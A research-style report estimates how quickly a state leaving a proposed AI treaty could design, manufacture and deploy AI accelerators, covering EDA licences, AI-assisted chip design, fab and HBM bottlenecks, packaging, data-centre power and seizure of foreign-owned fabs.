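Synopsys' contracts usually last two to three and a half years, and the company issues a new licence key each year (TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025)). A key is a small file that the software checks before it runs, so EDA software already depends on a permission that expires unless the vendor renews it. Nobody has shown that ASML's machines have such a feature.

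Accounts differ on whether customers can keep using the tools after a contract ends. The Chinese technology site Mydrivers, which TrendForce cites, expected that they could, and that they could maintain the tools themselves. Kundojjala and colleagues write that customers who stop paying for a time-based licence lose access entirely. The second account fits better with annual keys and the vendors' shift away from permanent licences, though some customers may still own older permanent ones.

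If the vendors refused to issue new keys after a treaty exit, the state's design companies would lose their tools over the following year, after an average of six months if their renewal dates were spread evenly. A government that planned ahead could have its companies renew just before it left, giving them almost a full year. That is enough time to redraw an existing accelerator for another node, by the estimate above, but probably not to design one from scratch.

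The state could also break the licence check. Schnitger, an industry analyst, expected the 2025 restriction to encourage pirated copies. An established company that sells chips abroad has good reason to avoid piracy, but a government that had just broken with its treaty partners might not care. A cracked tool would get no patches, but that would matter less on an established node, since the version that worked for last year's chip would still work for this year's. If the state rented its design tools over the internet, however, the vendor could shut them off the same day.

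An EDA cut-off has no effect on a chip that has already taped out, so it would not delay the Ascend 950 or any NVIDIA chip now in production at TSMC. It would mainly delay the next generation of chips and slow states that still had design work to do. It would not work against the United States, where Synopsys and Cadence have their headquarters and Siemens runs its EDA business.

### How far do Chinese tools reach?

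China has its own EDA companies, including Empyrean, Primarius and Univista. TrendForce's *China's EDA Self-Sufficiency Tops 10% in 2024* (2025) estimates that they met just over a tenth of the country's needs in 2024. The three foreign suppliers still had more than 80 percent of the Chinese market, according to an EE Times China figure cited by TrendForce.

Market share understates what the Chinese tools could do in an emergency, because most customers had no reason to use them while they could buy better ones. Huawei and several partners built tools for chips at 14 nm and above, and finished validating them in 2023. Reports during the 2025 restriction put the limit at 7 nm (Tom's Hardware's *Vital chipmaking software access restored to China*). In theory, that would be enough for SMIC's best nodes, which are all in the 7 nm class. Univista is the only Chinese company that covers all of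 digital verification, and it also sells fast chip-to-chip links for advanced nodes.

Even with a tool for every step, the state would still be far from designing a large accelerator. Each tool must work with the others and with the fab's PDK, and a designer who replaces the program that turns RTL into cells has to repeat every later step. Foundries develop their PDKs together with the EDA vendors, starting about two years before production. Rewriting this kind of software is risky even for experts. Mentor Graphics, now Siemens EDA, was the largest vendor in the late 1980s, but it fell to third place after it tried to rebuild all its programs at once and released them years late and full of bugs.

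The six-week restriction in 2025 gave Chinese companies another reason to do this work early. Synopsys' chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said afterwards that it had made customers hesitate over long-term commitments (DIGITIMES). Synopsys' revenue in China, excluding a company it had bought, fell 22 percent in its 2025 financial year, partly because local vendors were winning customers at older nodes. If local vendors keep winning customers, an EDA cut-off will be a weaker threat by the time any treaty is in force.

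### How much does AI shorten chip design?

The durations given so far are mostly for teams of human engineers using conventional software. AI is now speeding up their work, and the best evidence of this is a chip that has already been made.

OpenAI (2026) reports that its first accelerator, Jalapeño, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind. OpenAI used its own models to speed up parts of the work. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months, from the middle of 2024 to November 2025, because it counts from when OpenAI began hiring the team. Sixteen months is the better guide for a state that has to assemble a team, and nine months for a state whose engineers are ready to start.

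It is hard to tell how much of this speed came from AI. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not published the details of its design process by September 2026. OpenAI says its models shrank one type of computing unit by 8 percent and another by 10 percent, but these are savings in area rather than time. Broadcom, which has designed many accelerators for other companies, turned the logic into a layout and supplied the networking technology. A state cut off from foreign suppliers could not use Broadcom unless it was the United States. Jalapeño is built for running models rather than training them, although a state could choose a different balance.

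The time after tape-out shrank much less. By late August 2026, nine months after tape-out, OpenAI had been testing real chips for only three months. A corrected version was in the fab, and Shan and colleagues expected production to build up gradually during 2027. Some of that wait was a commercial choice. The first version already ran several large models well, so a government might have put it into production immediately.

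Narrower AI tools have a longer record. By early 2025, Cadence had counted more than 1,000 tape-outs that used Cerebrus, its tool for improving layouts. Google's AlphaChip, which arranges the large blocks on a die, has also contributed to manufactured chips. Each of these tools automates one part of the design work, and engineers still do the rest.

Agents that attempt to design a whole chip had achieved less by the end of 2025. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey, found that no agent built on a language model had taken an industrial chip to tape-out without human help. It predicted that agents would design single blocks on their own in three to five years, and whole chips later.

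Progress soon looked faster than that forecast. In May 2026, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described an agent system that took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running language models. Its predecessor, about five months earlier, had designed only a simple processor, struggled with architecture and signal timing, and needed very precise specifications. In July, Synopsys (2026) and NVIDIA announced agents that can work on chip designs for long periods unaided. *Can Agents Design Better Chips* then found that commercial agents wrote especially good RTL when they used tools that generate it from ordinary program code. These are all demonstrations or product announcements, not finished chips, and a design produced in 80 hours could still contain a fault that appears only once the chip is made.

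Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a design would normally take 18 months, with 65 percent of that spent on verification, 30 percent on layout and 5 percent on final checks. If AI made verification four times faster and layout twice as fast, design time would fall to about six and a half months. Masks and first silicon would still take two to three months, and a second round would take as long again. These physical steps make up a larger share of the delay as design gets faster, and AI can reduce the time they take mainly by getting the first version right, which avoids a second round.

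A treaty that stopped the development of stronger AI would not take these tools away. The MIRI draft allows people to keep using older models, so a state could presumably design chips with the models that existed when the treaty began. The bottom row of the table may therefore already overstate the time needed by a state with strong AI models and good engineers, which might reach tape-out in less than a year.

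### A ban on designing better AI chips

Article VIII of the MIRI draft is meant to stop chip design from advancing. It restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of manufacturing them. The treaty body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring.

Over ten or fifteen years, such a rule would erode some of the skills a breakout needs. Engineers who had designed accelerators would retire or move to other work, and a third of the American chip workforce is already over 55. Fewer people would remember why a particular layout had failed or how a memory interface behaved on a certain node. Companies would still design phone, car and network chips, though, which would slow the loss. Engineers on those chips would use the same EDA software and often the same PDK, but they would lack experience with very large dies and high-bandwidth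 memory.

The limit on manufacturing research could even help a state reuse an old design. Normally a foundry keeps revising its processes and eventually replaces them. Intel took 22 months to get from an early process design kit (PDK) for its 18A node to the production version, and each revision of a PDK can force designers to change their layouts. If the treaty froze the fab's process, a layout from the year the treaty was signed might still print correctly a decade later.

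Keeping such a design would be easy. The layout file for a large chip is a few gigabytes or more and fits on a portable drive. The full set of simulations and tests behind it can take up petabytes, but the fab doesn't need most of that to make the chip again. The state would also want the programs that test the finished chips and the software that runs them, which are also small enough to copy.

Under a treaty that let fabs keep making AI chips, the state would have a design in daily use and no need to hide it. Under a moratorium, inspectors might ask for the design to be destroyed. Even if they watched a company delete its copy, they could not show that no other copy existed at the foundry, the mask shop or an engineer's home. Taking away the masks would delay production by a month or two at most if the state still had the file and a working mask shop.

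Designing a new accelerator would be harder to conceal. It normally takes a large team, a great deal of computing and months on emulators. Vendors of chip design (EDA) software also record which tools each customer's engineers use, so a treaty body with access to those records might notice an undeclared project. This evidence would be ambiguous, because a large phone or server chip needs the same tools, and there would be none if the state used Chinese or pirated software. AI agents would shrink the team, leaving fewer people who might report the project.

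The secret design would have a serious weakness because the state could not make a sample to test while inspectors were in the fabs. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and a large fault could delay production by 6 to 12 months after the exit. A proven older chip would not carry that risk, so a cautious planner would probably keep both designs ready and start with the older one.

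The memory that an old accelerator design needs would eventually go out of production. Each generation of high-bandwidth memory has its own electrical interface, and a chip designed for one generation may not work with the next. If memory makers had stopped making the older generation by the time the state left the treaty, the state would have to persuade one of them to restart production, or redesign the accelerator's memory interface and go through tape-out again.

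## How long from the first wafers to a working training cluster?

Even with a fab running and masks ready, a withdrawing state would probably need six months to a year to get its first new accelerators working in a data centre. A large cluster would take longer, and how much longer would depend on how many accelerators the state could finish each month. Memory or packaging may limit that number before the fab does.

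### Processing the wafers

Chipmakers measure a fab's speed in days per mask layer. An average fab takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take 0.8, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. The article dates from before fabs used EUV in volume, so it is a better guide to SMIC's lines than to TSMC's newest ones. WikiChip puts TSMC's first 7 nm node at roughly 87 masks, so a wafer would take 70 to 130 days at those speeds. TSMC's 5 nm node needs about 81 masks with EUV and would have needed about 115 without it. SMIC's N+3 probably needs between 87 and 115 masks. At 100 masks, a wafer would take 80 to 150 days.

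More recent figures point towards the slow end. Yinug's article for the US chip industry's trade association, *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, gives 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction* found that the average time a wafer spends in the fab has grown by 14.8 percent a year since 2020, a rate that would double it in five years. Some of that growth comes from chips having more layers, so it would be wrong to double the time per layer as well.

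Wafers spend most of this time waiting in front of machines, according to EmbeddedRelated, so a fab can finish each one sooner by starting fewer. In the simplest queueing model, waiting time is proportional to u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the machines are busy. If SMIC cut its use of capacity from 93.7 percent to 80 percent, it would start about 15 percent fewer wafers, but each would wait about a quarter as long. Real fabs don't follow this model exactly, though an ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that a nearly empty fab can run with hardly any queues.

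A fab can also give some wafers priority. Wafers travel in lots of up to 25, and staff can move an urgent lot to the front of every queue or carry it by hand between machines. This works for the first test chips but less well for a whole cluster, because the other lots have to wait, and if most lots are urgent, none gains much.

### Making the memory

Memory makers can work at the same time as the processor fab, but they may take longer. According to TweakTown, TrendForce estimated in 2024 that HBM takes more than six months from wafer start to final packaging, 1.5 to 2 months longer than ordinary server memory. The extra work includes making vertical connections through each memory chip, then stacking 8 or 12 chips on a base die. Epoch AI assumes a shorter time for China, five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the accelerator. Packaging takes about two of those months, which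 leaves about three for the memory.

If the memory is new, the accelerator's designer also has to check that it works with the accelerator. TrendForce's *Manufacturers Anticipate Completion of NVIDIA's HBM3e Verification by 1Q24* (2023) estimated that this takes two quarters. A state could avoid the wait by keeping the memory its accelerator already uses, and save more time by stockpiling finished stacks before leaving the treaty.

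### From finished wafers to working servers

Packaging can't begin until both the processors and the memory are ready. Epoch AI estimates one to four weeks for testing and cutting up the processor wafers, then about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. It puts packaging lead times at six to ten weeks. ECIA, an association of electronic component companies, estimates four to eight weeks for final assembly and testing.

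Server makers then mount the accelerators on boards and fill racks with them. Little public evidence exists on how long this takes, but two to six weeks seems reasonable for a product they already know. A new design can take much longer. NVIDIA had trouble manufacturing its first racks of 72 Blackwell chips, and Huawei's newest system is meant to connect 8,192 chips.

Installation can be very fast. NVIDIA reported that xAI began training on its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024, 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI had NVIDIA's full support and used a chip that other customers had been running for more than a year. It could also start training before every rack was in place.

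Large clusters break down often, so engineers have to find faulty chips, cables and switches, and save the model's progress regularly so that training can resume after a failure. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour.

Immature software could cause longer delays than faulty hardware. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent its own engineers. DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA chips. Huawei, however, reported training its own model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 Ascend chips in 2025. A state whose developers had already trained models on its domestic chips would therefore have a considerable head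 start.

| Stage | Time | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 10 to 20 weeks | Once the masks are ready |
| Testing and cutting the wafers | 1 to 4 weeks | After wafer processing |
| High-bandwidth memory | 13 to 26 weeks or more | At the same time as the processors |
| Packaging and final test | 6 to 10 weeks | When processors and memory are both ready |
| Server assembly | 2 to 6 weeks | When the first accelerators pass their tests |
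| Installation, networking and fault-finding | 3 to 12 weeks | When the first racks arrive |

The range for server assembly and the upper end for installation are rough allowances. Only the slower of the two parallel paths counts towards the total, so the pipeline time, from the first wafer start to the first accelerators ready for training, is:

pipeline time = max(processor wafers + wafer testing, memory) + packaging + server assembly + installation

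This gives 24 weeks (about five and a half months) with the shortest times in the table and 54 weeks (just over a year) with the longest. Memory is the slower path in both cases, so a state with a stock of HBM could save a few weeks.

### Packaging in Taiwan and the United States

Taiwan has far more wafer capacity than it needs for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 325,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 5 nm in the last quarter of 2025, about 14 times the 23,000 calculated earlier for NVIDIA. TSMC has much less capacity for CoWoS, its main advanced packaging method, which is expected to reach 90,000 to 110,000 packaging wafers a month by the end of 2026.

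An accelerator takes up more room on a packaging wafer than its processors do on a processor wafer, because the memory sits beside them. In 2026 TSMC's largest packages are 5.5 times the size of the largest single die, so no more than 15 fit on a wafer. One processor wafer holds enough dies for about 30 accelerators, so TSMC would need at least two packaging wafers for every processor wafer if it used its largest packages. TSMC could switch its phone-chip lines to AI chips, but it has no comparable reserve of packaging lines, because AI accelerators already use most of that capacity.

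Packaging has delayed AI chips before. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA* traced an earlier shortage of the company's accelerators to packaging rather than wafers, and TSMC expected to need a year and a half to clear the backlog. TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity roughly sevenfold since the end of 2023. SemiAnalysis reported that packaging limited Blackwell as well, and that NVIDIA planned a simpler version with one processor die and four memory stacks. Other companies, such as Amkor and Samsung, could package this version. A state in a hurry could also simplify its design, but the accelerator would be weaker.

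Taiwan would also need memory. In January 2026 NVIDIA held $3.8 billion of raw materials, and Epoch AI assumes the part meant for AI accelerators was mainly high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At the rate NVIDIA probably spends on HBM, that supply would last about six weeks at most. If South Korea refused to sell more, Taiwan would depend on whatever it had stockpiled and the memory Micron makes on the island.

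The United States, by contrast, can make the wafers but would struggle to package them. TSMC's Arizona fab has been making Blackwell wafers in volume since October 2025, according to NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*. But I-Connect007 reported that those wafers still had to be packaged in Taiwan, and it expected Amkor's new packaging plant in Arizona to open in 2027 or 2028. If the United States left a treaty before then and Taiwan refused to help, the Arizona wafers would pile up unpackaged. Intel has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico, but engineers would have to adapt NVIDIA's chips to Intel's different packaging method. The United States could also run short of HBM, because Micron makes most of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

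South Korea is much better placed. SK Hynix and Samsung earned 83 percent of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung does its own advanced packaging.

### Memory in China

China is short of HBM, and its stock of foreign memory is running out. By Epoch AI's estimate, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of 2024, and will use up the last of them in 2026. Its estimate for Huawei's 2026 output shows how much the company still depends on other sources:

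| Memory | Accelerator | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM made in China | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

Only about one accelerator in six has Chinese HBM. That averages 20,000 a month over the year, although production should be much higher at the end than at the start.

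ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is leading the effort to replace foreign HBM. In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* described CXMT's HBM as still in early verification, along with an older generation that Fujian Jinhua, the company that lost its suppliers in 2018, was developing. By August, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, a newer type, and planned to expand production in 2027, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*.

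*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, October 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT still planned to begin limited production within two months, because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory that they were paying several times the normal price for foreign HBM on unofficial markets.

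CXMT earns 10 percent of the world's revenue from DRAM, the memory that HBM is made from, so it already has many wafers it could use for HBM. But it would need more of the tools that make the vertical connections, and SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* identifies this need as the main obstacle to converting ordinary memory lines. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. At the yields Epoch AI assumes, 30,000 wafers a month would eventually supply enough memory for roughly 80,000 of Huawei's 950DTs a month. The October yields suggest that China will take longer to reach that output.

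Packaging is less of a problem for China than memory. Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience in assembling and packaging chips, and export controls don't cover many of the tools they need. But each failed package wastes good processors and memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of Huawei's packages work. At that rate, Huawei would need parts for 125 accelerators to make 100 that work.

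### What slower memory costs

Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 use the same processor dies, so they show what an accelerator loses without HBM. Both can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The 950DT can move 4 terabytes of data a second between its memory and processors, while the 950PR can move only 1.6. The accelerator's real speed is limited by whichever runs out first:

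speed = min(peak operations per second, bytes moved per second × operations per byte)

The 950DT reaches full speed on tasks with at least 250 operations per byte, while the 950PR needs at least 625. The 950PR would therefore run at 40 percent of the 950DT's speed on a task with 250 operations per byte, but both would run at full speed on a task with 1,000.

Much of training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, with many hundreds of operations per byte, so slower memory slows this work only a little. Generating text involves far fewer operations per byte, and the 950PR would be about 2.5 times slower at it. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a great deal of text and learns from the results. A cluster without HBM could therefore handle the first part of training fairly well but would be much slower at reinforcement learning.

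Using an older generation of HBM causes a smaller loss of performance. One person familiar with CXMT's HBM3E told Reuters that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's earlier HBM3, which moves about a third less data per second than true HBM3E.

### Data centres and power

A state could build its data centre before leaving the treaty, so construction would delay the cluster only if the chips were ready first.

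Published build times vary widely because they measure different things. Finke's four months for the fastest frontier data centre matches the first Colossus, which xAI put into an existing factory building. Finke's twelve months for the fastest gigawatt site is a planned time. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (January 2026) reported that the largest American sites were taking from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. When satellite images don't show when a building started operating, Epoch AI assumes it was about 150 days after the roof was finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. A state that left the treaty with an empty but finished building could do much of this work while its wafers were still in the fab.

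Supplying power can take much longer than constructing buildings. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, an article about American sites, describes how Meta put accelerators in large tents in Ohio to save construction time, while the local utility was struggling to keep up and had paused new data centre connections. According to the article, a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years and a transmission line about ten, and the backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s.

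A first cluster might not need any new power stations. If each accelerator drew 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 100,000 of them would need 150 to 200 megawatts. A government could free that much power by disconnecting older AI chips or closing a few large factories. Power would be a serious limit only for much larger clusters. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts, at least 150 times as much, would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, and the United States and China would probably find it easier than most countries to meet such demand.

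### Calculating the time to a cluster

If the data centre is ready, the time to a cluster has two parts:

time to a cluster = pipeline time + accelerators needed / monthly output

Suppose the pipeline takes 8 months, the state wants 100,000 accelerators, and it can finish 20,000 a month. The first accelerators are ready after 8 months and the last ones 5 months later, so the cluster takes 13 months. The 100,000 is an assumption, not an estimate of how many accelerators a dangerous model would need. The table changes one number at a time.

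| Case | Pipeline (months) | Accelerators needed | Monthly output | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 8 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 13 |
| Shorter pipeline | 6 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 11 |
| Double the output | 8 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 10.5 |
| Ten times the output | 8 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 8.5 |
| A quarter of the output | 8 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 28 |
| Smaller cluster | 8 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 8.5 |
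| Larger cluster | 8 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 58 |

The pipeline takes up almost all the time when a state has high output or a modest goal, so extra capacity hardly helps, but its share becomes small when output is low or the goal is very large. It takes half the total time when the state needs as many accelerators as it can make while one batch passes through the pipeline, which would be 160,000 in the starting example. A treaty partner that wanted to delay a 100,000-chip cluster would therefore gain little by halving the output of a state that could make 200,000 chips a month. Halving the output of a state that could make 5,000 a month would add 20 months.

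Output would take time to reach its full rate. If it rose steadily from nothing to 20,000 a month over six months, the state would have 60,000 accelerators by then and the remaining 40,000 two months later, bringing the total time to 16 months. In general, a steady rise delays the cluster by half the length of the rise, as long as the state reaches full output before it completes the cluster.

A state that was already making AI chips under monitoring would leave the treaty with chips at every stage of production. It would only have to put its newest accelerators into servers, install them and get them working. If that took two months, the total time in the starting example would fall from 13 months to 7. Taiwan could be faster still. TSMC makes almost 500,000 chips a month for NVIDIA, and at that rate it could make 100,000 accelerators in about six days, so the cluster could be ready in a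 little over two months. Even cutting off the memory supply might not stop this. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of NVIDIA's unfinished chips have already reached packaging and have their memory assigned.

China's timeline depends on which memory it accepts. If it made an average of 20,000 950DTs a month with Chinese HBM, it would match the starting example. Huawei makes about 62,500 950PRs a month, and with those the total would be under ten months from an empty pipeline and under four from a full one. But each Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit performance of an H100, so the cluster would be equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

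### Checking the estimate against real chips

Companies rarely publish the dates of tape-out, volume production and the first large cluster for the same chip, but several recent chips provide partial checks.

NVIDIA's Blackwell is the best of these examples. In August 2024, the company told investors that it had changed one of the chip's masks to improve yield. It began shipping Blackwell in volume around the end of the year, and the cloud company CoreWeave opened its first Blackwell systems to customers in February 2025, about six months after the announcement. In July 2025, 11 months after the announcement, Elon Musk said that xAI was training on 30,000 of the processors, sold as the GB200. The formula would give about eight months for a cluster of that size, since NVIDIA was making far more than 30,000 a month. The estimate is in the right range but may be a little optimistic, though xAI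 was only one of many customers and a government could send every chip to a single site.

NVIDIA's next chip, Rubin, took longer. NVIDIA said in August 2025 that Rubin had taped out, and Epoch AI lists the first full racks for the second half of 2026, 10 to 16 months later. That period includes making masks, testing the first chips and making any corrections, which all come before the pipeline in the formula. NVIDIA also had commercial reasons to wait. TrendForce (2026) reported that strong demand for Blackwell had led the company to revise Rubin's production schedule.

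Huawei began mass production of the 950PR in early 2026 and planned to ship its first 8,192-chip Ascend 950 system in the last quarter of that year. At 62,500 accelerators a month, it could make 8,192 chips in four days, so most of the six to eleven months between the two dates must have gone into developing the larger system and its software. A state that had to develop a new kind of server as well as a new chip could easily take longer than the assembly and installation time in the table.

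The growth of xAI's Colossus cluster can be used to check the second part of the formula. According to Epoch AI, Colossus grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. By then NVIDIA had been making H100s for two years, so the production pipeline was full and the time to expand depended only on the number of chips. xAI added about 18,000 a month, close to the 20,000 in the starting example.

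## What happens to foreign-owned fabs inside the withdrawing state?

A withdrawing state may also have foreign-owned fabs on its soil. Its government could seize them in a day and gain the buildings, the machines and most of the staff. The owners would keep much of the knowledge needed to run the fabs and could ask suppliers to stop serving them.

### Which fabs are foreign-owned?

The most important cases belong to South Korean and Taiwanese companies. Four are in China and three in the United States.

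| Site | Owner | Main products | Could it make AI processors or their memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND flash, about 270,000 wafers a month | No |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM, 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month | Possibly HBM, after a conversion |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | NAND flash, about 100,000 wafers a month | No |
| Nanjing | TSMC | Logic chips at 16 nm and 28 nm | Only outdated processors |
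| Phoenix, Arizona | TSMC | Logic chips at 4 nm | Yes, it makes NVIDIA processors now |
| Taylor, Texas | Samsung | Planned for logic chips at 2 nm | Yes, once it is in volume production |
| Austin, Texas | Samsung | Logic chips at 14 nm and above | Only outdated processors |

The figures for Xi'an and Dalian come from a Business Post report relayed by TrendForce, and the figure for Wuxi comes from SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026).

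NAND flash keeps data when the power is off and is far too slow to replace HBM. China also has its own supplier, YMTC, whose share of the Chinese NAND market reached 38.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Kwon 2026, *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*). Flash memory from Xi'an and Dalian would therefore do little to speed up a breakout.

Wuxi would be more useful because it makes DRAM, which HBM is built from. SemiMedia reports that about 90 percent of its output uses the 1a process, and Samsung built its HBM3E from its own DRAM of the same generation. But SK Hynix stacks its HBM in South Korea, so Wuxi would need tools for making vertical connections, which China already lacks. Wuxi may also be unable to finish its 1a wafers alone. South Korean newspapers reported in January 2024 that SK Hynix planned to send half-processed wafers from Wuxi to South Korea for their EUV layer, since it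 could not install EUV machines in China. If it still does this, a seized Wuxi fab would have to make that layer with several DUV exposures or return to its previous process.

TSMC's Nanjing plant could make processors like NVIDIA's V100, an accelerator from 2017 that TSMC produced on a refined version of its 16 nm node. Eight V100s match one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but use more than three times as much power. TSMC originally planned to process 20,000 wafers a month at 16 nm in Nanjing. With 60 dies on a wafer and a 70 percent yield, that capacity would produce 840,000 processors of this size a month, equivalent to about 105,000 H100s. Huawei's expected output for 2026 averages about 73,000 H100-equivalents a month. But each V100 needed four stacks of HBM, and China doesn't have enough HBM for the better accelerators it already makes.

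The American sites are more useful for AI. TSMC's Arizona fab already makes NVIDIA's processors, and Samsung agreed in 2025 to make Tesla's AI6 chips at its fab in Taylor, Texas. If the United States withdrew, these fabs would be among its most valuable.

### What would a seizure give the government?

The government would get the fab's unfinished wafers along with its machines. If each wafer takes three months to make, Wuxi would have more than 500,000 in progress, but they would become ordinary DRAM. The Arizona fab would have unfinished NVIDIA processors, which the US government would want much more.

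The machines in foreign-owned memory fabs might be worth more to China than the memory they make. DRAM fabs use DUV immersion scanners, and SMIC may have some of the same models, so China could strip the seized scanners for parts to keep SMIC's running. NAND fabs could similarly supply parts for etching and deposition tools. Moving a whole scanner to SMIC would take months, but a spare laser or wafer stage could help much sooner.

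Local engineers would know how to run the fab from day to day, including the quirks of individual machines, but some of the staff would be from abroad. In 2024, about half of TSMC's roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. TSMC has since hired more Americans, but Taiwan could still call home some of the site's most experienced people.

### What could the owner withhold?

Each step in a fab follows a recipe, a set of machine instructions that specify settings such as gas flow, temperature and time. The fab needs working copies of its recipes on site, so it would not necessarily lose them if the state seized it. But some of the software that sends recipes to the machines may depend on servers at the company's headquarters, and chipmakers don't publish enough about these systems to show how much a fab could do without those servers.

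Headquarters also has the experimental results behind the recipes and the engineers who developed them. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan and copies them to its plants abroad. If yield fell at a seized plant, the local staff would have to find the cause without those engineers. They would also have no access to improvements made after the seizure.

A foundry's customers own the chip designs. The fab has masks for the products it makes now, but it may not have the files needed to replace those masks or make anything else. Seizing TSMC's Nanjing plant would not give China NVIDIA's latest designs, which the plant couldn't produce at 16 nm anyway. The United States could get the design files from NVIDIA in California. But TSMC makes most of its own masks in Taiwan, so Intel's mask shop might have to learn TSMC's requirements before the United States could replace a worn mask.

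The owner's quickest response would be to recall its foreign staff, disconnect the plant from the company's network, and stop sending masks and materials. It could also ask toolmakers to end service, with the effects described earlier. It could warn customers not to buy the plant's chips, but a government making chips for its own cluster would not care much about lost customers.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, warned in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factory "not operable" because a fab depends on a "real-time connection with the outside world" for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software, NBC Bay Area reported. He did not describe a plan to disable the machines. According to the Taipei Times (2022), he also warned that an interruption would cause economic turmoil in China, which suggests that he meant his remarks partly as a deterrent.

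Liu was talking about an invasion of Taiwan, and his argument applies less well to TSMC's plants abroad. The Nanjing plant uses older processes, for which China can supply more of the tools and materials itself. The Arizona plant would still have access to American toolmakers. Even an advanced fab cut off from all outside supply would have some stocks to use up. "Not operable" is therefore a reasonable description of what a fully isolated EUV fab would eventually become, but it is too strong for the first weeks.

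Some people have proposed destroying the fabs instead. Ash Center's *Global Semiconductor Supply Chains* describes the "broken nest" strategy, in which Taiwan would destroy its own chip industry if China invaded. A company would find this much harder at a plant abroad, because most of the people ordered to wreck the machines would be citizens of the host country and could face prison.

### How Nexperia split in two

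Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, China, is the best recent example of a chip plant breaking with its head office. The dispute began in the Netherlands, where Nexperia is based. The company, owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, mostly from wafers processed in Germany and Britain. Before the dispute, the Dongguan plant packaged about 70 percent of Nexperia's European-made chips.

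On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block major decisions at Nexperia because it feared that the company's technology and production would move to China. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, who had founded Wingtech, and gave an administrator control of almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia. On 4 October, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The Chinese unit then told its staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands.

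Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on 26 October, saying the Chinese unit had not met its payment terms. Two days later, Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico because it lacked chips. China began allowing exports again in early November, about five weeks after the ban, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the company remained divided. The Chinese unit said its stock would last past the end of the year, and it looked for wafers from Chinese suppliers. In February 2026, the Dutch court ordered an investigation of the company and kept the chief executive suspended.

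A withdrawing state could expect something similar if it seized a foreign fab. The Dongguan plant had enough staff, machines and stock to keep working without its headquarters for a while. But it could not make its own wafers, and the European plants could not get all of their wafers packaged elsewhere. Diodes and transistors are also much easier to replace than AI processors. The Wuxi fab without an EUV step, or the Arizona fab without packaging in Taiwan, would also lack a necessary production step and would have far fewer alternative suppliers.

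### Russian takeovers after 2022

Russia's experience suggests that a seized plant can restart fairly quickly if the government accepts a worse product or finds another foreign partner. That experience comes from other industries, because Russia had no advanced foreign chip fabs to take.

Renault sold its Russian businesses in May 2022, reportedly for a symbolic rouble each. They included its controlling stake in AvtoVAZ, the maker of Lada cars, which had halted most production that spring because it lacked foreign parts. AvtoVAZ resumed in June with a simplified Lada that had no airbags or anti-lock brakes. Renault's Moscow factory had stopped in March and didn't make cars again until November, when it began assembling a model from the Chinese company JAC under the old Soviet brand Moskvich.

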